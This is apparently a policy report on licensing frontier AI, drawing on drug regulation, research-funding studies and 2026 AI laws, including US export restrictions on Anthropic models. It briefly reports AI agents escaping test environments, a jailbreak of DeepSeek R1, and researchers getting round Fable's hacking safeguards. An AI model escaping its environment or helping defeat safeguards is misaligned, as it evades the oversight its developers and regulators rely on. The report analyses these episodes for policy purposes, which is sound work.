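With so few frontier developers, an agency could study each application properly, whereas data protection officials have to deal with millions of apps. But a small agency may depend heavily on a few people, and the FDA official with a grudge against drug companies shows how much one person can block. Losing one of six frontier developers to licensing would also hurt competition more than losing a thousand app developers, which might barely affect the app market.

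Delay hurts a developer much more when progress is rapid. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a developer that waits 7.2 months, the extra delay for a pioneering medical device, could face rivals who match its model with about a third of the computation. Seven months is also roughly the lead that American developers are thought to have over Chinese ones. Drug and device companies usually have patents that keep competitors away after approval, although waiting for approval uses up part of the patent's life. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an economic model in which three more years of protection for the highest-risk devices would increase development effort by about 13 per cent. Extra protection would do little for an AI developer whose model was already out of date.

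AI has no settled safety test, which also counts against licensing, at least for now. Drug companies know roughly what a convincing trial looks like, and device approvals became faster once the FDA wrote its expectations down. AI developers would all be like the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device, applying to an agency unsure what evidence to ask for.

In 1937 a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and *Certified Safe* describes how FDA inspectors went round the country and recovered the remaining 234 gallons. Nobody could do that with published model weights, because they are so easy to copy. Approval before release therefore matters more for published weights than for a drug, which its manufacturer can withdraw. The argument is weaker for a model that customers can use only through the developer's website, since the developer can switch it off.

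However, an unapproved foreign drug can't harm an American patient until somebody brings it into the country, whereas a criminal can use a foreign AI model against Americans from anywhere. A national licence for AI therefore prevents a smaller share of the danger than one for medicines, and burdens domestic developers at least as much.

A licence that covered only security during training would avoid some of these problems. Like the pathogen rules, it would require guarded premises, checks on staff and a record of who holds what. An inspector can verify all of these without predicting what a model will do. A licence that required proof that a model is safe would be closer to the 1962 drug law, but without an equivalent of the clinical trial.

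## What research incentives achieved in other fields

Governments have also paid for research for decades, and the results can be easier to evaluate than those of licensing. Funding programmes usually have a cutoff between applicants who get money and those who don't. Companies just above and just below the cutoff may be almost identical, so researchers can follow both groups to see what difference the money made.

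### Small grants to energy companies

The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme requires eleven US agencies to spend part of their outside research budgets on small firms. A firm first competes for a Phase 1 grant, worth up to $150,000 in 2013, to show that its idea can work. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied the programme at the Department of Energy. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, 11 on average, without knowing how many will win. If two win, the second-ranked firm gets a grant and the third gets nothing, although the officials may have seen little difference between them. A Phase 1 grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent in an early version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014).

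A later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), covers more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. It weights each patent by how often later patents cite it, as a rough measure of quality. A Phase 1 grant increased patenting by about 250 per cent on that measure, and raised employment by 19 per cent and revenue by 15 per cent.

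Phase 2 grants achieved much less per dollar. They doubled weighted patents but had no significant effect on jobs or revenue. On the report's averages, a Phase 1 grant produced about 30 extra weighted patents at $5,000 each, and a Phase 2 grant about 20 at $50,000 each. Too few firms applied for Phase 2 to compare those just above and below the award cutoff, so Howell compared all the winners with all the losers. That method tends to overstate a grant's effect, so the true gap between the two phases may be even wider.

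One explanation is that many of the best firms never applied for the larger grant. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which Howell summarises her research, reports that almost 40 per cent of Phase 1 winners did not apply, and that these were disproportionately firms that had raised venture capital. The rules excluded companies that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors. Grants also did less for regular recipients. Each earlier award reduced the effect on patents by 20 per cent, and seven companies had each applied more than 50 times.

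For security research, this favours many small first grants to newcomers over a few large ones to established recipients. But $150,000 would rent only about 100 AI chips for a month at the $2 an hour assumed earlier, so some experiments on large models would need more.

### A tax credit with a new size limit

Britain gives smaller companies more generous tax relief on research than large ones. From August 2008, a small company could deduct £175 from its taxable profit for every £100 it spent on research, and a large one £130. A small company that made a loss could take cash instead. At the same time, the government doubled the size limits for counting as small, raising the asset limit from €43 million to €86 million.

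In *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020) compared companies whose assets in 2007 were just below €86 million with companies just above. Companies had little reason to stay under that limit before it took effect, and the data show no crowding below it. After the change, the companies below the limit more than doubled their research spending, and their patents rose by about 60 per cent. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate that from 2006 to 2011 the whole scheme produced about $2 of private research for every $1 it cost taxpayers.

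The rise in British patents suggests that much of the extra research was real, but patents rose less than research spending did. Firms may have relabelled some other spending as research, or the extra projects may just have been less productive. In a study of Chinese firms that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite, about 30 per cent of the additional research was relabelled spending.

These companies responded far more than the frontier developer in the earlier examples would, probably because many of them were short of money. A developer that spends billions of dollars a year on AI is in a different position, so the study supports a credit for small security companies much better than one for the leading laboratories. The study also found that companies working on similar technology patented more, even if they had not received the relief. That is encouraging for security research, where outsiders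 get most of the benefit.

Tax credits can also fail. More than 14 countries and most US states offer them to angel investors, people who put their own money into start-ups. Howell and other economists found that the American credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18 per cent but did not appear to create high-tech companies or jobs. Some of the money went to company insiders and entrepreneurs' relatives, who would have invested anyway.

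### Specifying a product or asking for ideas

The US Air Force traditionally used its SBIR money to request specific products, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared winners and losers near the award cutoff in both kinds of competition. They focused on 2,283 firms that had applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

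| Outcome by early 2023 | Average among the firms | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | 17 per cent | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital | 7 per cent | +12 points | No positive effect |
| At least one patent | 11 per cent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Another award from the programme | — | No effect | More likely |

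Open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer military connections, but that does not fully explain the difference in results between open and conventional awards. Open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to the conventional programme, and conventional awards increased patenting when the topic was loosely worded. The Air Force's larger Phase 2 awards had no measurable effect.

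A later contract shows that one of the armed services wanted the technology, but not that it worked well. The open programme is also young, and its winners may yet become as dependent on awards as winners of the conventional programme. Because the Pentagon is an enormous customer, part of the value of a $50,000 award was the chance of a contract worth millions, whereas a start-up with a better way to protect model weights has only a handful of potential buyers.

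An agency that asked for ways to make model weights harder to steal might still get better ideas than one that asked for a particular kind of chip enclosure. With an open call, the agency also doesn't have to specify the technology in advance, as it would for a prize or a purchase commitment, but it needs judges who can compare very different proposals.

### Whether public money replaces private money

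*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) found that public research money increased private research spending rather than replacing it, both in data on industries across OECD countries and in data on individual French firms. This effect is hard to measure because governments often fund industries that are already growing. The paper therefore used predicted changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on how well an industry is doing.

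This is good evidence against the idea that public money generally replaces private money, but the extra private research may not have the same purpose as the public research. A company that develops a radar for the military may then spend its own money on selling radar to airlines. An AI developer that learned from publicly funded work how to control its models better might respond by building more powerful ones.

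Grants do seem to displace private investment at the companies that depend on them most. In both the energy and the Air Force programmes, this appeared to happen at larger firms that won many awards.

Who pays also affects what researchers do with their results. Howell and other economists followed researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell. These researchers became about half as likely to found a high-tech company and twice as likely to appear on a patent, and they published less. This was partly because companies had replaced some of the federal money and, unlike the government, usually claimed rights over the results. £1 million for safety research is therefore worth less to the public if it comes from a company that claims such rights.

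### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. The scheme began in 2009 under Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain the terms, which they had helped to design. A manufacturer signed a ten-year contract to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it got a share of the fund that depended on how much it promised to supply. The designers expected a need for 200 million doses a year, so a promise of 30 million earned

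30 ÷ 200 × $1.5 billion = $225 million.

In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 300 million doses. Each manufacturer received an extra $3.50 per dose on about the first 64 million, or 21 per cent of the total.

Linking the money to capacity gave manufacturers a reason to build larger factories. Under a simple subsidy that paid any supplier a fixed amount per dose, a sole manufacturer could have built a small factory and still eventually collected the whole $1.5 billion. A government that promised to buy secure AI hardware could likewise pay more to a supplier that committed to equipping more data centres.

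By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine and receiving more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018, nearly half of children in the eligible countries were fully vaccinated, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate the number of lives saved at 700,000.

That figure measures the effect of the vaccine, which might have spread even without the commitment. To estimate the commitment's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the slower rate, 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

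This is a comparison with one other vaccine, and Kremer and colleagues admit that they have no valid way to know what would have happened otherwise. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside review of their paper, recommends further checks on the estimates. An earlier evaluation, Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, found coverage three to four times as high as for two other vaccines at the same stage. But it also credits other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization. Gavi itself spent another $3.3 billion on pneumococcal vaccines between 2009 and 2020, more than twice the commitment.

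The evidence that the commitment produced new inventions is much weaker. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) objects that one pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and that Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the money. MSF argued in *Development Today* that both companies were already well advanced in developing their newer vaccines for rich countries. The final evaluation for Gavi found no evidence that the scheme had sped up the development of new vaccines, although the scheme did encourage manufacturers to put several doses in one vial, which made each dose cheaper.

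Supply grew but fell short in the early years. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. It also thinks the price was too high. Kremer and colleagues reply that paying too little is the worse mistake. By their calculation, $3.50 a dose was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 per cent risk that the manufacturers would refuse. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both companies later kept supplying the vaccine at $2.90. So the donors probably overpaid, but they may still have been right to offer the higher price given what they knew.

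The case for using such a commitment in AI security is therefore strongest where a product already works but few people have it. The pneumococcal scheme is poor evidence that a commitment would produce a device nobody knows how to build. Kremer and colleagues suspect that commitments for distant goals might do more good overall, but they understand why politicians avoid them. A company with a nearly finished product lobbies harder than one with an early idea, and may try to get its rivals' approach excluded from the specification. A politician may also leave office before a commitment to a distant goal produces results.

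### The record of prizes

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 prizes that organisers offered in advance for reaching a goal. Twelve had paid out, one had made a partial award, two had ended without a winner and three were still open. The median time from announcement to award was three years. DARPA's contest for self-driving cars took one year, and a prize for private spaceflight took nine. Google's prize for landing on the Moon ended after 11 years with no winner.

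Twelve successes out of 15 completed prizes is a good record, but Cuéllar and colleagues chose the 18 prizes as examples, and 15 of the 18 came from one organisation, XPRIZE. They also propose 18 new prizes for donors to fund, so they had some reason to present prizes favourably. Organisers choose goals that they think someone can reach. A prize for proving that a model will never deceive its operators could easily have a much lower success rate.

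The list shows whether someone met the conditions, but not whether the same people would have done the work anyway or whether anyone used the result. According to Cuéllar and colleagues, the US government has supported more than 1,300 such prizes. A researcher could draw 100 at random and check what had become of the winning inventions five years after the award.

### Measuring attacks that never happen

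All of these studies measure countable outcomes, such as patents, revenue, investment or doses, but success in security means a theft or accident did not happen. Patents are a particularly poor measure of that success, because a researcher who discovers a way to steal model weights should not publish it. Revenue can also mislead, since good security research sometimes gives a company reason to delay a product.

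The pneumococcal vaccine is the closest comparison to security research, because both prevent harm and protect people other than the buyer. Researchers can estimate how many deaths the vaccine prevented because pneumococcal disease is common and they know roughly how well the vaccine works. More than 150 million children were immunised and an estimated 700,000 lives were saved, or about one for every 214 children. A funder could make a similar estimate for attacks on hospitals' computers, which happen often, but nobody can yet do so for the theft of a frontier model.

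Security research may also attract less private money than these studies suggest. Energy start-ups raised venture capital after winning grants because investors hoped to share in future sales. A company selling protection for data centres could attract investors for the same reason, but free repairs to shared software generate no sales. The government should expect to pay for most of that work for as long as it continues.

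### Adoption without a mandate

Most countries eligible for Gavi support adopted the pneumococcal vaccine, although no international rule required them to. Gavi paid most of the price, and each country's own children benefited. But India, by far the largest eligible country, waited until 2017 and then began in only a few states.

The users of a security tool may benefit much less from it. Suppose a publicly funded chip enclosure is free but slows the chips by 5 per cent. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier examples costs $4.8 million a day, so it would lose computing worth about $88 million a year. A developer that expects theft to cost it $50 million a year would turn down the free enclosure, even if theft would also cost everyone else $1 billion. More research might reduce the 5 per cent slowdown. Otherwise the government would have to require the enclosure or pay the developer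 to use it.

Clean energy has the same difficulty. Grants helped start-ups invent things, but NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* notes that the absence of a carbon price holds back sales. Customers who pay nothing for pollution have less reason to buy equipment that reduces it. Howell's report for the Department of Energy had no data on whether anyone installed the grant-supported technology, so the improvement in patents and revenue does not show how much pollution fell. There are already signs of weak demand in AI security, where few infrastructure operators have adopted the AI Cyber Challenge's tools.

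American car policy combines regulation with research funding. In 1970 the government created agencies to set safety and emissions standards. Cuéllar and colleagues note that individual manufacturers might have found these standards difficult to adopt alone. More recently, the government has funded university research on safety and fuel efficiency. But this brief history does not show how much the standards or the research achieved, or whether each made the other more effective.

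None of the studies above compares a subsidy, a rule and a combination of the two, so the argument for combining them rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. A government could test it in ordinary cybersecurity with, for example, 400 hospitals. For a year, it could pay for repair tools in 100 of them, require another 100 to fix serious flaws within 30 days, do both in a third 100 and leave the rest alone. Inspectors could then count the serious flaws still open in each group. People might object if only some hospitals had a legal duty, but if the duty would eventually cover all of them, officials could choose at random which started first.

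## AI laws already in force and what has been observed

Several governments already regulate frontier developers, but most only require them to disclose information. China comes closest to licensing, because a company there needs official approval before it offers a chatbot to the public. None of the laws in the table requires approval to start a training run. The table lists laws that require disclosure at the top and laws that require permission at the bottom.

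| Law | Dates | Who is covered | Before training | Before or at release | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Nothing | Publish a report on the model | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same | Nothing | Much the same | Nobody |
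| Illinois, SB 315 | Passed the legislature in 2026 | Much the same | Nothing | Much the same, plus independent audits of the developer | Nobody |
| US executive order | October 2023 to January 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations | Report the plan to the Commerce Department | Report safety test results | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | Notify the Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it | The European Commission |
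| China's generative AI measures | Since August 2023 | Public services that could influence opinion | Nothing | Pass a security assessment and complete a filing | The Cyberspace Administration |

### Reporting to the US government

The 10^26 threshold in American bills comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, according to CSIS. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planned to train, a model above the threshold, but they didn't have to wait for a response. They also had to report how they protected the training run and the model weights, and the results of their safety tests.

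In September 2024 the department proposed detailed regulations that would require companies to report each quarter on any training run planned for the next six months. It expected the rules to cover at most 15 companies and to take 5,000 hours of work a year in total. At $200 an hour, that would cost the whole industry $1 million a year, about the same as five hours of computing on the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the regulations were final.

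The order left very little to evaluate. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's list of large models in May 2026 had only three above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. All three came out after the order was revoked. Training of Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 may have begun early enough for the companies to report it, but the reports were confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything useful. The clearest lesson is that a president can quickly end a duty that rests on an executive order, so a developer deciding whether to build a secure data centre over three years would have good reason not to count on such a duty lasting.

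### Europe's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A company that puts such a model on the European market must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

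If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it is among the most capable and therefore carries "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt the developer from these duties.

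A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is large but not especially capable, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. This is a sensible way to address efficient training methods, but the Commission has to notice the smaller model first.

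The notification rule comes closer than anything else in these laws to regulating the start of a training run. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces the amended law as of July 2026, a developer must notify within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. The run in the earlier examples would cross 10^25 operations on its third day. A company that decided on 1 February to start that run on 1 March would already know this, so it would have to notify by 15 February. It could then start on schedule even if it had received no reply.

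The Act also covers some internal deployment. According to the Commission, using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the processes it is used for are essential to a product or service for others. A model that only helps researchers build the next model probably does not meet that description, although the boundary is untested.

The Act describes the four extra duties only broadly, so a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. They must also bring in outside evaluators unless, according to CSIS, the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer can't find suitable experts. The second exception could apply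 often while so few people are qualified.

### The first four months of European enforcement

For a year the Commission could only discuss these duties with developers. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order developers to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The maximum fine for a breach is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

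This is a power to halt rather than a licence. The European Commission says it still prefers technical discussions and will use its new powers where these aren't enough. It has not said how many notifications it has received. That number would be the most useful one for anyone designing a licence. If a regulator knew of 18 covered models and had received 12 notifications, for example, it would have good evidence of how far it could rely on developers to come forward.

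The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked one set of developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal discussions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He interprets the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their paperwork ready.

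The summaries also provide a rare measurement of compliance. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found 39 summaries a few days after enforcement began and judged that another 20 models should have had one. Compliance was therefore about two-thirds, a year after the duty first applied. Many developers published their summaries only as enforcement approached, so the prospect of a fine seems to have mattered.

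It is easy to check whether a developer has published a training-data summary, but much harder to establish whether it assessed its model's risks honestly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to European leaders whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results. A licensing agency would need that capacity even more, because an approval based on a false declaration would also reassure the public.

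The AI Office's first serious cases came from the summer's escapes from test environments. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes in October, and later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. No fine or order has followed, and it is not yet clear whether the Act would change how a developer runs its tests.

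Whether the Act covers testing is also disputed. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the law, argue that it does not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Even on the Commission's reading, it could act only after a loss of control, whereas a training licence would let officials inspect the test environment beforehand.

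Benifei also thinks the office is badly understaffed. It has around 125 staff, who have many duties besides frontier models. Pour Demain, a think tank that wants full enforcement, recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030. That is nearly three times the 60 specialists estimated earlier for an American licensing office, so the estimate may be too low.

American export restrictions, as well as staffing, can limit testing in the EU. After such restrictions, the EU needed months to get Anthropic's Mythos model tested, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. If European law had required a test before release, the American decision would have kept the model off the European market for those months.

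### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws followed the failure of a much stricter California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. CSIS reports that European supporters of AI safety would have considered it too burdensome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is much milder, but its coverage is limited in much the same way.

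Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it judges catastrophic risks, protects model weights and decides on internal use. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report covering the model's intended uses, the risk assessments and any outside involvement in them. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but lacks that protection. Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three.

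The Illinois text goes furthest because it requires independent audits. Earlier versions of California's and New York's bills also required outside checks, but legislators removed them from the final versions, in New York after fierce opposition. The provisions that survived tend to resemble what leading companies were already doing. Twenty developers had voluntarily committed to safety frameworks under the 2024 Seoul agreement, so the frameworks now on their websites are weak evidence that the state laws work. The laws may matter more later, by preventing a company under financial pressure from dropping a promise.

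CSIS provides a possible baseline for measuring the new laws' effect. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven developers reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological terrorism. If that number rose to seven by 2027, the laws would be part of the reason, though the incidents of 2026 probably would be too.

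Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. For Illinois, the Future of Privacy Forum lists a deadline of 72 hours, while CSIS lists 15 days. A more serious limitation is the definition of an incident, which the Future of Privacy Forum says generally requires actual harm, such as an injury or property loss. The theft of model weights might not be reportable if the thief has not yet used them. California's emergency services office is due to start publishing anonymous summaries of reports in January 2027, so there is no official public count yet.

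The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's maximum for repeat violations is $3 million, about the cost of 15 hours of computing on the 100,000-chip cluster. A European fine of 3 per cent on a company with $5 billion in annual revenue would be $150 million, about the cost of a month of the same computing. Public embarrassment may deter a developer more than California's fine, which fits a law that relies mainly on disclosure.

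### Costs, delays and newcomers

There seem to be no reliable figures for what any of these laws costs a frontier developer. Such figures would be hard to produce because a company that tests its models for hacking skills would do some of this testing without a law, and only the extra work is a cost of regulation. As a rough guide, 50 full-time compliance staff at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year. That is 0.6 per cent of spending for a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, and 10 per cent for a newcomer that spends $200 million a year.

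Most newcomers are exempt from the state laws because their revenue is below the limit. The EU's 10^25 threshold has no revenue limit, and a training run of that size would cost only about $14 million at the prices assumed earlier. A start-up could therefore face the full set of European duties before it had any revenue. It is unknown whether this has discouraged anyone, because companies that never started leave no record, and the high cost of chips and researchers would have stopped many of them anyway.

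There is better evidence that rules without finished standards are expensive. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and slow national authorities made the compliance burden heavier than legislators had expected. The first makers of new medical devices had the same problem with the FDA. The EU did not postpone the duties for frontier models, which already had a code of practice.

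Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, but the best-known cases came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 and to the EU two months later, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU its next model that could handle images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It was then in a dispute with privacy officials over training on users' posts. A comparison of European release dates before and after August 2025 would have to separate the effects of the AI Act from those of privacy law, and now from those of American export restrictions too.

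### China's filing system

China's filing procedure for public chatbots works like a release licence. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly any general chatbot. The company carries out a security assessment and submits it to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. Officials also test the model themselves by asking it questions, and the company can't launch until they accept the filing.

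A technical document from February 2024 sets out what the assessment should contain. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of legitimate ones. The limit on refusing legitimate questions, which stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything, is a good idea for any licensing scheme. But most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. A 90 per cent pass mark may be tolerable for offensive answers, but it would be disastrous for questions about pathogens, because it would allow one dangerous answer in ten.

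The measures exempt research and development that does not provide services to the public in China, so they do not require official approval for a training run or internal deployment. They regulate services, and it is not at all clear that publishing model weights counts as one.

Approval has sometimes been slow. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but released it to the public only at the end of August, with the first group of approved chatbots. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed on its first attempt without a clear explanation and had needed months to gain approval. But the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The system evidently did not keep newcomers out, although many of the services were similar applications rather than frontier models.

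It is much harder to say whether the system slowed frontier development. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders while it has been in force, so it has not crippled them. They might have been closer without it, or the difference might be tiny. American chip controls began ten months before the filing rules and probably did more to hold Chinese developers back. Learning from American models helped them, as did a home market without ChatGPT. Comparing the date each company published a model's weights with the date it launched the same model as a Chinese service would at least isolate the delay in launching finished models, though not any effect on what companies chose to train.

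The evidence on safety is no more favourable. In 2025 CAISI tested a version of DeepSeek's R1 model with a common jailbreaking method and found that it complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI belongs to a rival government, and it ran the downloaded weights without the filters on DeepSeek's website. Those filters may well satisfy the Chinese regulator, but they do not stop criminals from misusing the weights on a private computer, and the filing system was not designed to prevent that.

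## The US government's 2026 restrictions on model releases

In June 2026 a Commerce Department order took two frontier models off the market within hours. The department relied on export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to let foreign nationals use the models, which were its two newest. The United States has no equivalent of China's filing system, and this episode is the closest it has come to trying licensing.

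### A voluntary review

Ten days earlier, President Trump had chosen a voluntary system. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for that decision while still developing a model. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which the developer and officials choose together.

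The administration had considered going further. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", and a draft in May gave the government 90 days of access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. An earlier draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the final order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that officials could use this influence against companies in conflict with the administration.

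Officials can't cite the order's section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence, but they keep their powers under other laws.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was released only to vetted organisations for defensive work.

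At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and its own staff. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

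The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the researchers had seen only routine defensive work. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

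Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the June order. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, following a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The EFF, a digital rights group, objects that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary review. Two weeks after the order, the government restricted an OpenAI model too, which weakens the theory that it cared only about punishing Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than a legal order.

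### Which standard the government applied

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible standards for restricting a model. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials ask whether the model lets an adversary do much more than existing tools allow. Under a capability standard, a dangerous ability is enough to justify a restriction, even if other models have it.

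In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same things that the Amazon report describes. If those results are right, the behaviour in the report would not justify a restriction under the incremental-risk standard, and under the capability standard the government should also have restricted GPT-5.5.

Officials' better argument is that Fable and Mythos share a model, so a small gap in Fable's safeguards might lead to a larger one that exposes everything Mythos can do. Waiting for proof could mean acting too late. Gold describes the government's concern in roughly these terms in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. However, Anthropic expects every safeguard in the industry to have some narrow weakness, so recalling a model for each weakness would leave few on sale. The company also reports that CAISI researchers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

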